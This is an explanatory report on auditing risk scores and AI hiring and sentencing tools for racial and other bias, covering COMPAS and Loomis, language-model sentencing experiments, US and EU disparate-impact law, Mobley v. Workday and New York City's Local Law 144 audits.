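An auditor can at least work out how large a difference in policing would be needed to explain the whole gap in rearrest rates. In ProPublica's data, the rearrest rate for Black defendants was about 1.3 times the rate for white defendants. The two groups could have reoffended equally often if Black reoffenders were 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as white reoffenders. The auditor can then look for evidence on whether a difference of that size is plausible for the offences concerned. It is less plausible for violent crime, where the racial breakdown of arrests resembles the one in victims' reports, than for drug offences.

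A sentence can also distort the record by changing whether someone reoffends. Someone in prison can't commit a burglary outside it, so the follow-up period should count only time at liberty. If a treatment programme prevented a high scorer from reoffending, the lack of a new offence isn't evidence that the score was wrong. ProPublica studied people assessed before trial, so its error rates may not apply to sentenced offenders.

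### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on these tools began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

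Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check their accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, that they described groups instead of him, and that they took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores.

A defendant can see the report and dispute the facts in it. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that put his previous arrests at 12, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other evidence showed the scores were too high, but he had no right to learn how COMPAS weighs each answer.

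Finding a mistake in the data may not help someone who doesn't know the tool's weights. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* describes a prisoner who found an error in his COMPAS data but couldn't get his parole decision changed, because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. An auditor with access to the software could check this in minutes by correcting the entry and rerunning the software. Courts could require vendors to do the same for any defendant who finds an error.

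The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The Broward data support that reasoning, since ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether an accurate generalisation about men might still be unlawful.

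The ruling allows a judge to consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of that supervision. The scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

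An offender who can't be supervised safely will usually go to prison, so a score that influences the judgment about supervision also influences the decision to imprison. The court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can verify that claim for a single defendant.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

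- the vendor has kept the weighting of factors and the calculation of scores secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

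The court expected the state to update the warnings as new evidence became available. A document from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections describes norming COMPAS on the state's own offenders, which partly addresses the fourth warning. Norming sets which raw results count as a 1 or a 10 by comparing each person with others in the state. It doesn't test whether people who score 10 reoffend more often than people who score 1, so it can't replace a validation study.

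### Tools in use at sentencing

Sentencing is one of several uses for risk tools, and a study of one use is weak evidence about another. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial, and federal officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment after sentencing. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* counted nine states that gave judges risk scores at sentencing in 2016.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin surveyed states' rules on these tools in the same year. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk and needs assessment, and Ohio required its corrections department to choose a single validated tool for purposes that included sentencing. Pennsylvania had ordered that an instrument be adopted to help determine sentences. Indiana's highest court encouraged the use of such tools, while Louisiana allowed some courts to use them. Some of these rules may have changed since, so an auditor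 should start by finding out which tool, version and cut-offs the court uses.

*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis, found that a defendant's COMPAS risk level in Wisconsin may not correspond to the length of the sentence. Loudermilk Bhatia treats this as a sign of inconsistency among judges. The Loomis ruling should also produce roughly this result, since it bars judges there from using the score to set the severity of a sentence.

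There is little evidence on how well the tools work for different races. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, most of which had been tested in only one or two US studies, often by the people who developed them. ProPublica found that COMPAS had almost identical ranking accuracy for Black and white defendants, at about 62%. Northpointe's own study reported 67% and 69%, respectively. Other studies cited in the Loomis ruling found that COMPAS predicted reoffending better for white offenders.

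Newer studies of a tool may not test its use in sentencing. The University of New Mexico's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* compares the scores with misconduct inside a jail, to check whether staff are classifying inmates well. A good result wouldn't show that the scores predict crime after release. The study also illustrates why tools need regular retesting, because the share of bookings for felonies had risen and the county's detention policies had changed since the previous validation in 2020.

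### Language models and invented defendants

Matched tests of language models don't depend on rearrest records. An early and influential example is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues. They gave models something an imaginary defendant had said, in either African American English or Standard American English, with no evidence about the crime. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others.

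Those models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now obsolete, and no court would decide a case on one remark. But the study showed that a model can react to dialect even when nobody mentions race, and real case files are full of quoted speech from interviews and phone calls. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of a user's race, sex and age in their writing also changed models' answers to questions, including legal ones. An audit should therefore vary the wording of the judge's request as well as the defendant's identity.

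The most detailed sentencing experiment uses Chinese cases. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 real judgments and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which the detail could matter in law, such as the defendant's occupation when the charge is accepting bribes. They then asked 16 language models to sentence the defendants.

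At a temperature of zero, changing a detail altered the sentence a model gave in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of these changes could be random, so the researchers also tested whether each detail consistently raised or lowered sentences. In 14 of the 15 models tested at this temperature, more of the 96 comparisons were statistically significant than chance could plausibly explain. When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, the models were generally more lenient to women, and when household registration did, they were harsher to people registered in rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

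The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so the largest percentage errors must have been sentences that were far too long.

Hu and colleagues found that the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to show more bias, probably because they had learned to imitate judges, including their prejudices. An auditor who measures accuracy against past sentences may therefore give higher scores to more biased models. Rearrest data can create a similar problem, because a tool can score well on them by copying the police.

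The results don't show how large each bias was in months, and most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and didn't reason before answering. The one reasoning model, from DeepSeek, did no better.

Models can also be more even-handed than judges. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) tested language models on a case adapted from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, which earlier researchers had given to human judges. Those researchers had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. This swayed the judges, but the models, like law students, ignored it. The result is encouraging, but it covers one case and one kind of irrelevant information, whereas Hu and colleagues tested 65 kinds.

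The role a prompt assigns to a model can also affect its decisions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views and hear statements from defendants of various backgrounds. Across 432,000 decisions, the juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was, and an emotional plea could make the verdict harsher. The experiment measured verdicts, not sentences, but it suggests that an audit of a neutral prompt wouldn't cover a court that told the model to reason like a particular judge.

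### Court rules and actual use

Official guidance in the United States generally discourages judges from handing decisions to a language model. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says interim guidance cautions federal judges and their staff against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. The guidance consists of general suggestions, and each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that required AI training for judges.

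New York has gone further with an interim policy that binds every judge and employee in the state court system. It restricts which AI models court staff may use and what they may use them for, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*.

Guidelines for judges published by Texas Bar Practice warn that a judge who takes information or advice from an AI tool may rely on material that the parties have had no chance to rebut. Loomis at least saw his scores. If a judge privately asked a chatbot how dangerous a defendant was, the defence might never know there was anything to challenge.

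The known cases of courts using language models differ greatly from the experiments. In October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained factual errors, as Murph (2026) reports in *Guardrails First*. Both judges withdrew their rulings, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Neither case involved a sentence. AI used as evidence has affected a sentence, however, in Arizona, where a court threw out a man's sentence because the victim's family had shown an AI-generated video of the dead man speaking, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*.

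A model used for drafting or summarising could still influence sentences, even if nobody asks it to choose one. If a clerk uses a model to summarise presentence reports, it might leave out a steady job or a drug treatment programme more often for some defendants than for others. A court could check by having the model summarise matched reports that differ only in the defendant's identity, then counting which facts appear in each summary.

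## When is a measured disparity unlawful?

Even a large gap between groups doesn't by itself make a tool unlawful. Under US employment law, the employer can justify the tool. A defendant who challenges a sentence under the Constitution has to prove that someone meant to discriminate. Federal agencies have stopped much of their disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, although the main employment discrimination statute hasn't changed.

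### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

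In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win, and Congress partly reversed that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise federal agencies, sets out the three steps that a claim has followed since then:

| Step | Who must prove it | What an audit can supply |
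|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant | Selection rates for each job, with a significance test |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Evidence that the tool predicts performance in that job |
| The employer refuses an alternative that would serve it with a smaller disparity | The applicant | Results from a search for other models or rules |

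Suppose a CV-scoring tool recommends 300 of 500 white applicants for a supervisor's job (60%) and 200 of 500 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio is 0.67, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap, so the applicants have strong evidence for the first step. The employer then has to show that people with higher scores make better supervisors. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to use another version of the tool that works as well and would have recommended 57% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants.

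The first step requires more than an unequal workforce. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company had mostly non-white workers in its cannery jobs and mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that the workers also had to identify the practice that caused this imbalance. An auditor should therefore compare the groups immediately before and after the tool's recommendation, because a gap in final hires could come from the interviews.

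As an exception, the 1991 Act lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. Applicants might rely on this exception when a language model scores their CVs, because nobody can reliably tell which part of a CV lowered its score.

### Evidence that the tool predicts performance

At the second step, employers usually defend a selection procedure with validation evidence, which shows that it measures or predicts something the job requires. The 1978 guidelines recognise three kinds. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores correlate with measures of important parts of the job, such as sales figures or supervisors' ratings. Content evidence shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct evidence shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as attention to detail,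 that matters for doing the job well.

CVs and games aren't samples of the work, so the vendor of a tool that scores them will usually need criterion-related evidence. Suppose an employer hires 200 people whatever their scores and rates their work after a year. If 70 of the 100 highest scorers do well, compared with 50 of the 100 lowest, the correlation is about 0.20. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 1% of the time.

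Most employers instead hire only high scorers, which usually makes the tool look less predictive than it is. Statisticians can correct for the missing range of scores, and the guidelines require a validation report to describe any correction.

The outcome that a validation study measures also matters. Eightfold, for example, counted interview invitations and job offers as success, but these don't show how well the chosen people did the job. An auditor should also check which job the vendor studied. Title VII requires a practice to be job-related "for the position in question", so a study of call-centre staff is weak evidence for a tool used to hire warehouse supervisors.

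### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. According to a Justice Department press release, the order's objection is that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups' outcomes differ. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can influence which cases the government brings.

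The change has gone furthest in lending. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not use neutral criteria as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. Lenders must also still give refused applicants reasons. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down, but didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

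Federal policy on employment changed after the Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in an opinion of 9 June 2026, that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July. According to HR Daily Advisor, the Labor Department also withdrew rules for federal contractors that had included the guidelines, effective 26 October. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reported a similar retreat at the Federal Trade Commission in August.

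In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines, Law360 reported. That month it also submitted a draft final rule to repeal its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records*. Neither submission changes the law until the agency issues a final rule. In June the White House had extended its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), but the EEOC plans to repeal those too.

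Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are still law, and applicants can sue under them after filing a charge with the EEOC, whether or not the agency supports the claim. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. But in January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims.

State law matters more as a result. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest without federal help. In employment, Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Illinois has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026. Since October, employers in Connecticut haven't been able to defend themselves by pointing out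 that software made the decision. The state's civil rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

### The argument about race-based decisions

The Office of Legal Counsel claims that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit can either justify its requirements at considerable expense or adjust its hiring until the disparity disappears. The office argues that the law therefore pushes employers to make hiring decisions by race, and that the government may not pressure others to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself. It also considers validation under the guidelines too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

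The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent, and would make all three steps harder for applicants. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, both at the start of a case and later. Courts would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, so only an arbitrary practice would fail. An alternative would have to work equally well and cost no more, and the employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. An alternative like Upstart's Model 2, which slightly lowered expected profit, would fail.

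This reading is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and defines that word to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to restoring the part of *Wards Cove* that Congress overturned. Congress also stated that it was codifying "business necessity" as the Supreme Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*, and it set the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The office cites *Wards Cove* for its strict test of alternatives, although four justices had proposed much the same test in 1988.

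*Griggs* is another obstacle, because the company lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that there was a serious risk of hidden intent. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the justices' suspicion, but their ruling did not depend on it.

Fear of liability plausibly leads some employers to decide by race, but the office offers a legal argument and one main example and gives no evidence of how often this happens. Employers can also reduce their risk without considering anyone's race, by dropping requirements that don't predict performance. In lending, NCLC argues that Congress modelled the credit statute on *Griggs* and then amended it several times without removing the effects test.

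The Supreme Court may still side with the office. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited certain voting-rights claims to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the office applies the same reasoning to employment.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has extended the argument to collecting data on workers' race and sex, which she said may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In July 2026 the agency voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers record this data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said it would damage the agency's ability to protect workers. The reports cover employees, so losing them would matter less to an auditor than losing records of applicants.

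### The risk in correcting a disparity

The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates outperformed the others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would have lost such a claim.

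An employer that finds a gap therefore has to be careful about how it closes it. Measuring selection rates changes nobody's result, but setting a different cut-off for each group does. The 1991 Act expressly forbids this for employment tests, so US employers cannot use the separate cut-offs that Chouldechova suggests for balancing error rates. Rescoring applicants after seeing the results is also risky, since people who had passed could lose their places because of their race, as in New Haven.

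It is safer to change the model for everyone before it scores anybody. In *Ricci*, the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. For example, an employer might find from group data that a penalty for long commutes excludes many Black applicants without improving predictions. It could then remove the penalty for all applicants.

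The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion makes even this less certain. It treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, but it also treats refusing an equally effective alternative as possible evidence of intent. An employer that finds such an alternative could face a claim whether it adopts the alternative or not.

Employers also lost a defence in July 2026, when the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Until then, they could answer some discrimination claims by showing that they had relied on the guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). An employer can reduce its risk by recording a job-related reason for every change to a tool and by testing for gaps that disadvantage any group. The tests should include white people and men, because Title VII protects them too and some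 language models favour Black or female candidates.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US case on AI hiring tools has run since 2023 without a decision on whether the tools are biased. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after employers using its screening tools rejected him, by his account, more than 100 times. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

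Federal law forbids discrimination by employers and their agents, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable, because its product takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

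Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so without the agent theory it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group isn't the same as intending the harm. Similarly, a matched-application test can show that a model gives lower scores to applications with Black-sounding names, but not that the vendor intended this.

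In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite others to join a collective action over age discrimination. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. To be included, applicants must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI and not recommended, and the AI must have either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. The group could be very large, since Workday stated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period.

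Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer. Lin answered that statistics could prove a net effect across all employers. The pymetrics study is a reason for caution about such statistics, because pooled figures can mislead.

Workday has also argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, as HR Dive reports, but Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. The Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion, so its constitutional argument is less of a threat to the collective action than to the race claims.

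On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed, including claims by people who live outside the state. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the state law can make Workday liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the applicants had added both without permission.

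The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. On 29 May a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data, so it didn't have to produce it. The privilege ruling gives other vendors a reason to run audits through their lawyers. Those audits could help vendors fix their products, but rejected applicants might never see the results.

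On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. The applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

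Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. If the gap were much wider where the features were on, after allowing for differences between the employers and jobs, the features would be a likely cause.

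Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology doesn't look at protected traits.

### Proof of intent in sentencing

Title VII doesn't apply to criminal sentences, so a defendant who believes that a risk score is racially biased would usually rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law isn't invalid just because it affects one race more than another. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court added that officials must have chosen a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect isn't enough.

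The Court applied this rule to sentencing in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey because he hadn't proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

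The gap in false positives that ProPublica found in COMPAS would therefore not be enough to overturn a sentence on equal protection grounds. A defendant would also need evidence of discriminatory intent, such as messages showing that officials chose an input because it raised Black defendants' scores. A tool that used race openly would be much easier to challenge, since courts apply their strictest review to racial classifications.

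Federal funding rules used to provide another route. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies that receive federal money, which can include state courts and corrections departments, and Justice Department regulations under it prohibited some disparate impacts. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. In December 2025 the department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions, so it can no longer enforce them either.

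### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination" and doesn't require proof of intent. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or lender has to prove there was none.

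The burden of proof affects who needs the audit. A US applicant has to identify an alternative to a justified practice, while an EU employer generally has to show that less harmful means would not have achieved its aim. An employer may struggle to show this if it has never compared its tool with any alternative. The directive has no four-fifths rule, and a claimant can argue from a hiring rule's likely effect without a complete set of applicant records.

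Secrecy can also count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if staff couldn't understand a pay system, and women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system wasn't discriminatory. Applicants could try to extend this reasoning to a hiring tool with secret scoring, but they would still need some evidence that it disadvantaged their group.

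Protection under these EU directives depends on the characteristic and the kind of decision. The race directive covers employment and services available to the public, such as credit, while the general directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment and training. Neither directive covers criminal sentencing.

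## Have legally required bias audits worked?

Discrimination law gives employers reasons to test their hiring tools but rarely requires them to. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. Employers and vendors have since published more than a hundred audits, but most employers have published none, and researchers can't tell whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

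### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers tools that use statistics, machine learning or AI to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotion, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interprets that phrase to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

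| | What the law requires | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together, every year | No other groups, such as age or disability; auditors may leave out groups below 2% of the data |
| Independence | An auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result | The employer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Publication | A summary of the latest audit on the employer's website | The city keeps no public register |
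| Notice | A warning to applicants that a tool will assess them, and what it assesses | The employer need not offer another process unless a different law requires one |
| Penalties | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Applicants can't sue under this law |

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although rejected applicants might use the figure in a Title VII claim.

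### One published audit

pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* combines the vendor's own introduction with an audit that the firm BABL AI completed in July 2025. Harver, the owner of pymetrics, ran the tests itself on 474,711 people who had applied in 2024. BABL AI checked Harver's documents and methods, interviewed its staff, observed some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. These are the main results by race:

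| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16,908 | 59.0% | 1.000 |
| White | 63,086 | 57.1% | 0.967 |
| Hispanic | 15,030 | 54.2% | 0.918 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 53.9% | 0.914 |
| Race unknown | 317,513 | not published | not published |

The published tables show that pymetrics, across all its clients, recommended the larger racial groups at fairly similar rates, and men and women at almost equal rates. The tables contain no significance tests, but readers can run one using the group sizes. For the gap between Black and Asian applicants, z is about 12, so chance can't explain it. In its introduction, the vendor labels any ratio from 0.9 to 1.0 "No Evidence of Bias", which is too generous for a gap this certain, even if it turns out to have a fair cause.

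The summary gives no results for individual employers or jobs. Pooled figures hid adverse impact in some of the pymetrics positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied, and readers of the 2025 audit can't check whether pooled figures still do. Harver tested only its default cut-off, the 50th percentile, although clients can change it.

Two-thirds of the applicants had no recorded race. If 11% of them were Black, as among those who stated their race, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the overall ratio would fall to 0.8 only if pymetrics had recommended just 39% of these Black applicants. That is far below the 59% for Black applicants who stated their race, so the missing data probably don't hide a failure across the whole platform. But people who withhold details can differ from those who give them. The tables imply that pymetrics recommended about 64% of the Black applicants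 who stated their race but not their sex, compared with 58% of those who stated both.

BABL AI gave Harver a "pass" on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The disparate impact pass means that Harver had done and documented the required analysis. Harver could have passed with a ratio below 0.8 if it had supplied a justification. In its introduction, Harver says the audit ensures its tools are "fair and unbiased", but BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". BABL AI also lists nine characteristics that the analysis left out, including age and disability, and takes no position on whether Local Law 144 applies to the tool.

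### How many employers publish

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have put their audits where the students couldn't find them or sent notices only to people who applied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is ignoring the law from one that is exempt. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them.

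The students searched only about four months after the law took effect, and most of the employers in their sample recruit Cornell graduates. But published audits were still rare a year later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that ran until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### What the published audits contain

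Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, collected 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, in 13 reports. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

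Many of the audits were also unreliable. The city allows auditors to use "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which gives every group roughly the same selection rate, so the tool will usually pass however it treats real people. Other auditors calculated the ratio wrongly or defined it differently. In 54% of the audits at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

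In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% were below 0.8.

Employers could also publish results that had little to do with their own hiring. JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to share some of the same results. The rules let employers pool data, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

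### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The review found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. State auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits.

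The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, and they can't be used to estimate a citywide violation rate. The department had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

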